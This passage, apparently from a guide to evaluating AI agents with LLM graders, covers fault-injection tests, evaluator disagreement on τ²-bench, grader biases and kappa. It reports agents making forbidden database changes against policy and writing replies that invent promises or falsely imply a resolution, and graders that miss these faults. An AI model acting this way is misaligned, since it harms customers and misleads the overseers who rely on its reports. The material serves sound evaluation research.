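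The grader could not detect any of these faults, because it received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one. The figures make it look mediocre but useful only because it flagged some kinds of reply more often than others. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 runs in which the agent rightly escalated an order that was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Two of the four faults can only occur when a refund is due, which is why the grader seemed to detect them best.

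### Subtracting the flags on correct runs

Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A grader scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct ones, and 0 if it flags faulty and correct runs at the same rate, however high that rate is. These are the results for three graders on all six types of fault.

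| Grader | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama has the highest detection rate of the three, but it is useless as a grader because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The last column can differ from the gap between the two columns before it, because it counts a correct run once for every faulty run made from it and leaves out faulty runs whose originals the grader did not mark. Matching each faulty run to its original matters because a grader's false alarms can depend heavily on the kind of case, as they did for full-price refunds.

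The graders in the first two rows differ in what they saw and in what Mohammadi asked them to do. A further experiment separated the effects of these two differences, using the four faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| What Qwen2.5 saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check every step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The grader had to see the steps to find any of these faults, but the instruction also mattered. When it saw everything and was told to judge only the reply, it still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy.

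Telling the grader to check every step did not make it check the reply. One type of fault adds an invented promise to an otherwise correct run, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The step-checking grader caught only 9 of 50 such runs, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence about a voucher. It passed the subscription run with a stated confidence of 0.92 after checking all six steps and finding them correct.

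These are small models, and the faults are artificial. When Qwen2.5 acted as the agent for 60 runs, a rule-based checker found faults in 13, and the step-checking grader flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded like a resolution, a kind of fault missing from the artificial ones. The grader raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a shop's runs were faulty, nearly half of the grader's flags would be wrong.

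The method is still easy to copy. The shop can take runs that its staff have confirmed as correct, introduce one fault into each, and give the grader both versions. It should word each fault in several ways, since a grader may detect only one of them.

### Four evaluators on the same 2,160 runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared evaluators on runs by LLM agents. The tasks came from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 tasks under four sets of safeguards, three times each, which makes 2,160 runs. Four evaluators marked all of them:

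- **The state check**, which belongs to the benchmark, compares the final database and the agent's actions with a correct answer.
- **The LLM grader**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the messages and tool calls and returns pass or fail. It gets neither the correct answer nor the policy.
- **The grader with the policy** is the same model with the full policy document added to its prompt.
- **The simple rule** compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one. It uses no language model.

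In one run, an airline customer asked the agent to cancel a booking, and the agent did so even though the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely. The state check failed the run, the LLM grader passed it, and the simple rule reported a forbidden change.

When the LLM grader marked the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of runs. The grader passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the state check, and failed only 17 runs that passed it.

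To find out which evaluator was right, two people independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They settled disagreements by discussing the evidence. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

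| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM grader | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM grader with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The last row shows that someone who passed every run without reading it would have agreed with the human labels almost as often as the LLM grader did. On policy, no evaluator did better than passing every run, but the two people also found this question hard. They initially agreed on 65% of runs, and on 74% after clarifying the criterion.

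### Forbidden changes and the policy text

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed the database when it should not have. The LLM grader passed all 11, whether or not it was shown the policy. Its input had been shortened, so Im repeated the test with complete transcripts. The grader still passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. Im then tried two stronger models as graders on the complete transcripts.

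| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule's perfect result is partly due to how the 11 runs were defined. They are the runs in which the agent made an unexpected change and humans labeled its decision wrong. The rule flags every unexpected change, so it could not have missed any of them. It also used the benchmark's information about whether each task called for a change, which the LLM graders did not have.

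A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about the database, including runs where it failed to make a change or made one incorrectly. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the state check caught 40. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent made a change that the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the rule would pass an agent that refunded $380 instead of $38.

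With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change but failed 40 of the 55 correct runs, or 73%. Im concludes that the policy made Sol stricter without making it more discerning. The labelling rule may explain some of these wrong failures, because the two people had agreed to ignore missteps that the agent corrected before the conversation ended. A grader given the whole policy without that instruction might fail a run for those missteps. An evaluator who supplies a policy should therefore also tell the grader which breaches count.

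The evidence on forbidden changes comes from 11 runs on one benchmark, all the graders were OpenAI models, and Im was one of the two people who labelled the runs. But the comparison with the state check, which covers all 2,160 runs, also shows that the graders were lenient.

The study also shows how software that prepares a model's input can hide evidence. One safeguard used GPT-4.1 mini to approve or reject database changes before the agent made them. The software cut each message after 800 characters to keep the model's input short. In one run, GPT-4.1 mini rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs without safeguards, and the safeguards did not significantly reduce that rate.

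### Giving the grader a correct answer

Giving the grader a correct answer, or a list of what the task requires, can help where a policy document does not. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read images and then act through simulated phone apps. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received each task's completion criteria, the images and the full trajectory. It was instructed to trust tool results and the database but not the agent's own claims.

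Three experts labelled 100 of these runs, and the grader agreed with their majority verdict on 86. It passed 2 of the 56 runs the experts failed and failed 12 of the 44 they passed, so it was too strict, whereas Im's grader was far too lenient. The models and tasks also differed, so the completion criteria may explain only part of the contrast.

Like exact checks, reference answers can be brittle. If several outcomes are acceptable, the evaluator should list them or describe what they have in common.

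Even a good state check leaves some faults for a grader to catch. Ma and colleagues scored each run's final database from 0 to 1. Among runs that scored at least 0.8, their grader failed 52% for GPT-5.4 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 because the agents had ignored instructions, got information wrong or caused side effects. Some of these faults were visible in the database, since a run with one wrong name could still score above 0.8. An exact-match state check would have caught those faults without a language model.

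### Long tasks on a screen

Agents that operate a computer or phone produce screenshots, and a grader may have to examine hundreds of them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by phone agents across 59 apps, and people labelled each run a success or a failure. The researchers then tested six grading methods, each with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

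Showing four of the models up to 48 screenshots spread over the run, instead of only the last one, improved their accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. The final screen may not show that the agent changed a setting earlier. But more screenshots help only if they stay readable. With the total number of pixels held constant, GPT-5-mini reached 90.3% accuracy with 12 screenshots, 90.8% with 48 and 86.7% with 192 very small ones.

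A simple method that used 48 screenshots and one direct question matched or beat most of the elaborate ones. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for the method closest to it in accuracy. A method that relied mainly on written descriptions of the screen also worked with GPT-5-mini, reaching 88.2%, but it reached only 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, there were 48 such runs, and in 30 the methods rejected a successful run. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, and in 71 the methods accepted a failed run, often because the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest". Changing the grader model can therefore change which agents benefit from its errors. The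 choice of grader moved some agents by up to 13 places in the rankings.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the grader for more detail than success or failure. They divided 305 long tasks on Linux desktops into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For every step, the grader had to identify the subgoal the agent was working on, then say whether it was possible and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table compares the best grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second person who labelled the same runs. The scores give equal weight to each possible answer, so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common one.

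| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Over whole runs, Sol correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the second person's 95.6%, so a sub-metric based on completed subgoals could reasonably use this grader. It would not suit a sub-metric that rewards agents for recognising impossible tasks, because it marked far fewer subgoals as impossible than people did. People marked 15.3% of the targeted subgoals as impossible. Sol marked 9.7% without extended reasoning and only 5.1% at its highest reasoning effort, so more reasoning widened the gap.

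### A score, a verdict, a checklist or a comparison

A **pass/fail verdict** is the easiest output to compare with human labels, and it suits questions with a definite answer. But it doesn't show how close a run was to the passing threshold, and the grader's strictness is built into the prompt.

A **numerical score** lets the evaluator choose the cut-off later, but the prompt needs to define the numbers, for example by explaining how a 4 out of 5 for courtesy differs from a 3. Combining several verdicts also allows an adjustable cut-off, which is the number of votes required to pass. When Wang, Gu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini with all six methods and required three votes, 90.0% of the passes were correct and 93.3% of the real successes passed. Requiring five votes raised the share of correct passes to 95.1% but lowered the share of real successes that passed to 67.4%.

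A **checklist** breaks a vague question into definite ones, but it is only as good as its items. *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026), a framework unrelated to Mehta's CLEAR, used GPT-5 to score runs in three ways. GPT-5 either gave the whole run one score, scored each step separately and averaged the scores, or wrote a checklist from the user's request and counted the items the agent had met. The study used the AUC to measure how well each score predicted success. The AUC is the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, and guessing gives 0.5.

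The whole-run score had an average AUC of 0.76 across seven combinations of agent, model and benchmark, compared with 0.68 for the step average and 0.63 for the checklist. It was best in six of the seven. In a step average, good steps can offset bad ones, so one fatal mistake may barely lower the score.

On τ²-bench, many customers ask for something the agent should refuse, but GPT-5 wrote each checklist from the request alone, so the checklists rewarded the agent for complying. If a customer demanded a refund for a kettle that was too old to return, the checklist would probably include "issues the refund". The person or model writing a checklist needs to see the policy and the facts of the case as well as the request.

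In a **comparison**, the grader picks the better of two runs. This can be easier than assigning a number when quality is a matter of taste, but the better run may still be unacceptable, and the choice may depend on which run the grader reads first. Comparing six agents takes 15 comparisons per task, or 30 if the grader sees each pair in both orders, instead of six marks. The results have to be converted to win rates or ratings before they can enter a weighted total, and a win rate, like a min-max score, depends on which other agents are in the test.

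### One prompt or several

Ma and colleagues put five pass/fail criteria in one prompt: task completion, following instructions, valid use of tools, absence of side effects, and accuracy of information. Using one prompt takes less compute because the grader reads the trajectory only once, but it risks the halo effect that appeared when LLM graders marked essays.

Separate prompts let the evaluator show the grader only what each question requires. A courtesy grader needs the messages but not the database, and leaving out the outcome keeps a successful refund from raising the courtesy mark. Mohammadi's results also support separating the questions, because the grader that checked every step correctly still missed invented promises in the reply. A second prompt could ask it to list each claim in the reply and find the tool result that supports it. Mohammadi did not test such a prompt, so the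 shop would have to try it on paired runs first.

Asking the grader about every step and subgoal separately can take too many calls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues started this way, but an average run of 55 steps and nine subgoals needs about 500 calls just to establish which subgoals each step was aimed at. They eventually sent the whole run in one call, partly because the grader kept needing information from earlier calls. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle so many screenshots at once. Grading all 305 runs at the highest effort cost about $250 with Sol and $15 with Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

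A reasonable compromise is to use one prompt for each kind of evidence. The shop could have one for the agent's actions, one for the truth of its statements and one for its manner, and ask for separate scores within each.

### When to use a program, a model or a person

The evaluator can choose a method for each question in this order:

1. If the system's records settle the question, use a program.
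2. If answering requires interpretation, use an LLM grader, provided that it receives the evidence a person would need and has told faulty runs from matching correct ones in a test.
3. If the grader fails that test, or the policy itself is unclear, ask a person.

For the kettle refund, this gives the following division of work.

| Question | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent refund $38 exactly once? | Program | Payment records |
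| Did it verify the customer before paying? | Program | Order of the tool calls |
| Was the purchase within the 30-day limit? | Program | Order date |
| Is every statement in the reply true? | LLM grader | Reply, tool results and policy |
| Did the agent explain the refund clearly? | LLM grader | Messages |
| Does the policy cover a kettle damaged by hard water? | Person | Policy and full trajectory |

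The order date can also be used to apply Im's simple rule, which depends on whether a request calls for a refund. A deployed agent has no benchmark that provides this answer, but a program can often work it out from the policy's definite conditions.

A payment to the wrong person still triggers the veto, whatever the LLM grader concludes. A pass from the program means only that the agent broke none of the written rules. Mohammadi's rule-based checker caught every fault of four types but no faults of the other two types, because no rule covered them.

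People should read the runs on which the program and the grader disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, since both may have missed the same fault. Reviewers' time is limited, and annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. When the shop updates its agent, it can follow Im's suggestion to rerun the same tasks, apply the simple rule again and send people only the runs whose result has changed.

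## Checking the grader's agreement and biases

A grader can still mark badly when it has the right evidence and a clear question. The evaluator therefore has to compare the grader's verdicts with human labels, and then test it for biases common to LLM graders.

### The validation procedure

For the shop's refund agent, the comparison could go like this:

1. Draw a random sample from the runs the grader will mark, covering every agent and type of task. Add some runs that are likely to be faulty, because a random sample may contain too few.
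2. Have at least two people who know the work label each run separately, from its full record and without seeing the grader's verdict. They should judge what the sub-metric is supposed to measure, which may differ from what the grader's prompt literally asks.
3. Measure how often the people agree with each other. If they often disagree, clarify the question before blaming the grader.
4. Settle the disagreements, then compare the grader with the agreed labels. Count the faulty runs it passed separately from the good runs it failed.
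5. If the results lead to a new prompt, test that prompt on fresh runs.

People whose labels are used to check a grader should not see its verdict, because it can sway them. Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but labels revised to match the grader can no longer be used to check it.

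### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs on which the grader and the people give the same verdict. This can be high by chance, especially if nearly all runs are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the shop checks 100 runs.

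| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People pass** | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| **People fail** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The grader and the people agree on 88 + 2 = 90 of the 100 runs, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. By chance, both would pass a run with probability 0.92 × 0.94 and both would fail it with probability 0.08 × 0.06, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. The grader caught only two of the eight faulty runs. Someone who passed every run without reading it would have agreed with the people 92% of the time, but would have a kappa of 0.

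Kappa also depends on the share of faulty runs in the sample. A grader that is right about 90% of good runs and 90% of faulty ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the runs are faulty, but only 0.43 if 5% are. The extra faulty runs in the shop's sample will therefore raise kappa, so the shop should report the share of faulty runs and the two error rates beside it. Estimating the error rates well takes enough runs of each kind. If the grader catches two of eight faulty runs, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 7% to 59%.

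The agreement between people shows what kappa a grader could reasonably reach. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares human and grader agreement on existing datasets. On PandaLM, a set of paired answers to varied instructions, people had a kappa of 0.92 with each other and the best grader reached 0.75, so there was clear room for improvement. On a set of answers to technical questions, people reached only 0.56 and the best grader 0.62. It would be hard to show that another grader was better on that second set, because the labels are too uncertain.

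### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues measured kappa for their 21 graders on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which experts chose the better chatbot answer or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, labeled by correctness instead of taste. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. The table gives results for seven of the graders. "Flips" are pairs for which the grader changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

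| Grader | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
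| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The ranking of the graders depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Of the 21 graders, 11 moved at least four places between benchmarks. This is partly because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences can change the order, while the JudgeBench kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. A team that chose its grader from the MT-Bench ranking alone might pick Llama over MiniMax and get a model that is poor at spotting wrong answers.

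Norman and colleagues also report what they call kappa deflation: on MT-Bench, every grader's raw agreement is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well graders tell good answers from bad. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two figures are 0.849 and 0.511. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

pₑ = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

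But Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which makes sense with three possible verdicts. The two figures therefore can't describe the same comparisons. The raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of

0.511 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 = 0.67

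So about 18 points of the 34-point gap come from leaving out the ties, and the other 16 from the correction for chance. The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues supports this explanation, since GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were excluded and on 66% when they were included. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement exceeds its kappa by only about 6 points.

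The low MT-Bench kappas also reflect how much people disagree about these answers. With ties included, two people agreed on 63% to 67% of comparisons in the 2023 study, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.5 if chance agreement is one third. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.51 is about as good. Kappa is still the better figure to report, but a kappa of 0.5 may mean that the question is hard, the grader is weak, or both. Telling these apart requires knowing how often people agree with each other.

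### Position

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the way language models process text from left to right, but they did not test either idea. The most direct test for the bias is to swap the order of the answers and count how often the grader's verdict changes.

The share of wins that go to the first answer is a weaker test of position bias, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 chose the first answer about half the time on MT-Bench (within 2 percentage points), yet it changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Some of those flips may be random, since its verdicts also varied on identical inputs. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the graders tested for consistency, but it had the strongest position bias of all 21 graders.

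This bias has shrunk in the best models. In 2023, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap for 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 for only 24%, while Claude Opus 4.6 has since reached 96% on MT-Bench. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 pairs were harder. Both answers came from the same model, and even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. But Yang and colleagues found a similar difference between models within a single test, LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading pairs. The smallest grader, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and MiniMax-M2.7 on 15%.

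The usual remedy for position bias is to grade every pair in both orders, count a win only if the two verdicts agree, and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the number of grader calls. With many pairs, the evaluator can instead randomise the order, so that the bias affects all agents equally on average. Position bias does not arise when the grader marks one run at a time, which is another reason to grade that way for a composite score.

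### Length

Length is a reasonable clue to quality because longer answers often cover more, but a grader that relies on it will also reward padding. Zheng and colleagues tested this by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.

Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the grader's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, and they conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern. This result calls for some caution. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules that look only at the surface form of two answers can reproduce 67% of people's votes on MT-Bench. If length is one of the features behind those votes, a grader that agrees with people should show some correlation with length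 even if it has no bias. A near-zero correlation is therefore surprising, and it doesn't show how a grader would respond to padding.

Adding padding to an answer tests for length bias directly, because the content stays the same. When Yang and colleagues added fixed, harmless text, their measure of length bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Length bias has shrunk, but some current graders still have it. The shop can test its own grader by adding a polite restatement to replies that people have already labelled. If the mark for clarity goes up, the shop should add an instruction to the prompt not to reward repetition, then repeat the test.

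The labels used for validation can also have a length bias. Part of RewardBench limits the length of the preferred answers to prevent this. According to Chen and colleagues, the limit reversed the bias, so that always choosing the shorter answer is right for 60% of those pairs. Results on these pairs would therefore overstate the accuracy of a grader that favours short answers.

### Self-preference

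A grader may favour answers from its own model, perhaps because the style is familiar or because it makes the same mistake when grading as when answering. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but they had too little data to tell whether this was a real bias.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, designed a stronger test. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the models' names. For each answer, the measure of bias is

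self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is +2 places. All the graders rank the same answer, so a model can't get a positive bias just by writing better answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Hiding the models' names evidently did not prevent this, and revealing them reduced the bias by 0.09 places. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

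Earlier studies may have overstated self-preference by counting ordinary mistakes as favouritism. A grader that can't solve a hard problem may accept a wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed significant self-preference. In a composite score, an agent that makes the same mistakes as its grader gets points it hasn't earned, whether or not the grader recognises its writing.

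Objective criteria reduce this bias but don't remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", and counted how often graders passed requirements that an answer had failed. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake for its own code as for code from unrelated model families. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 judged about 97% of the requirements correctly, so it rarely made the mistake for the unrelated models. On instruction-following tasks, nearly all of the twelve graders favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

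On HealthBench, whose rubrics call for more judgment, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. A 10-point change in a sub-metric with a weight of 0.3 would move the total by 3 points. Llama 4 Maverick, however, graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that deduct points and on subjective criteria such as communication.

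The simplest remedy for self-preference is to choose a grader from a different family than any of the agents. If the agents cover every major family, the evaluator can use a panel of graders from several families. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Unlike position and length bias, self-preference is still common to all the recent models that Ansari and colleagues tested.

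### Leniency and marks that affect each other

A lenient grader passes work that should fail. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured this with 210 constructed answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. Zhu chose which facts to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known in advance, and often replaced a missing fact with a similar sentence on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced usable verdicts for 180 of the answers, accepting 10.4% of the missing facts and rejecting 0.1% of those that were present.

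Leniency raises weaker agents' scores more than stronger agents', because weaker agents have more faults for the grader to overlook. With these error rates, an agent that really meets 60% of its criteria would score 64%, and one that meets 90% would score 91%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 27.

A grader has more chances to be lenient on a finer scale. In Deng, Farber and colleagues' *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, graded pupils' science answers. Its kappa with the reference labels was 0.51 when the only labels were correct and incorrect, and 0.34 when there were five. It often called irrelevant answers partially correct. Some of the drop comes from the task itself, since people would also apply five labels less consistently.

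A grader may also overlook a change in how confidently an agent speaks. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues with edited scientific claims, all seven graders were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain, by an average of 12 percentage points. A customer-service grader might likewise notice when an agent promises refunds on all products, but not when "should arrive by Friday" becomes "will arrive by Friday".

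To check for leniency, the evaluator compares the two error rates for each criterion. In Zhu's study, 5 of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those items might remove many of the errors. The grader's prompt can also require evidence for a pass. A general instruction to be harsher could make things worse, because some graders are already too strict, as the one for *MM-ToolSandBox* was. If an error rate stays high, the evaluator can estimate it and correct the scores for it.

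One mark can also influence another, which is the halo effect that appeared in the essay study. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which graders confused qualities such as fluency and relevance, and applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's. The shop can test for this by making a reply curt without changing any facts. If the accuracy mark falls along with the courtesy mark, the grader isn't judging the two separately, and giving each its own prompt may help. No study described here has tracked leniency or the halo effect across generations of models, so it is unclear whether either has weakened.

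### A reliability figure that did not measure the grader

Some evaluators want a measure of reliability that needs no human labels. One candidate is KR-20, a formula for exams in which every item is right or wrong:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / variance of the total scores)

K is the number of items on the checklist and pᵢ is the share of answers that meet item i. The result is high when answers that meet one item tend to meet the others. An evaluator can calculate it from the grader's verdicts alone, and might take a low value to mean that the grader is unreliable.

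Zhu calculated KR-20 twice for the same 180 answers and got 0.522 with Claude Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 with the correct ones. A perfect grader would therefore have received almost the same mediocre figure. KR-20 depends largely on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, which kept the grader's error rate at the real test's 4.7% and varied only the spread of quality among the answers, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

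The near-identical results are partly a coincidence. Haiku's KR-20 would have been about 0.47 if its errors had been scattered at random, but they clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised the figure. This makes KR-20 even less useful, since repeated mistakes can make a grader look more reliable. Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the correct labels. If the two values are similar, the statistic can't show how good the grader is.

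### When accurate reports counted as hallucinations

A grader can follow its prompt exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Rodrigues (2026) describes such a case in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* and withdraws an earlier conclusion because of it.

A planner agent, a booking agent and an adviser agent planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent saw everything the others wrote. The original grader, GPT-4o-mini, flagged any statement incompatible with the facts. The hallucination rate it measured rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with full sharing, which looked as if the error had spread from one agent to the others.

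Agents that read each other's work also comment on it. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon although the task said Barcelona, the grader flagged the mention of Lisbon. Rodrigues had three models from different companies regrade the saved outputs and record, for each fact, whether the agent asserted a wrong value itself or only reported it as someone else's claim.

| Share of facts | No messages | Full sharing | Difference |
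|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original grader | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Wrong value mentioned in any way | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value only reported | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The last difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With full sharing, the planner and adviser attributed the wrong destination to another source in 49 of their 50 outputs. According to the majority of the new graders, they did not assert it in any of the 50. The original score had penalised the agents for pointing out a mistake.

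The new result includes only ten trials with full sharing, and people have not yet labelled the outputs. In later trials with Claude models as graders, the rate of asserted errors fell slightly if both graders had to agree and rose slightly if one was enough. Sharing may therefore spread a few errors, but the evidence doesn't support the large effect seen in the original grader's scores.

A high kappa would not have revealed this problem. The original flags and the new labels for any mention of a wrong value had a kappa of 0.71, so the models largely agreed on the question in the prompt. The evaluator would have found the fault only by asking people whether the agent had made a false claim. People in a validation study should therefore judge what the sub-metric is meant to measure, not just answer the prompt's question again. Saving complete outputs also helps. Rodrigues could not regrade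 the runs behind the first published version because only the grader's summaries remained. Regrading the later runs cost $2.71.

### Replacing the grader

Switching to a newer or larger grader may not improve accuracy, though evaluators often expect it to. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. They compared each model with the next on several datasets, making 18 comparisons in all. Only two showed a reliable improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. No grader was best on every dataset, and on PandaLM the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%.

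Larger upgrades to the grader model can clearly improve agreement. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench all three models had kappas between 0.45 and 0.46. A better grader may therefore show its advantage only on questions that have a correct answer.

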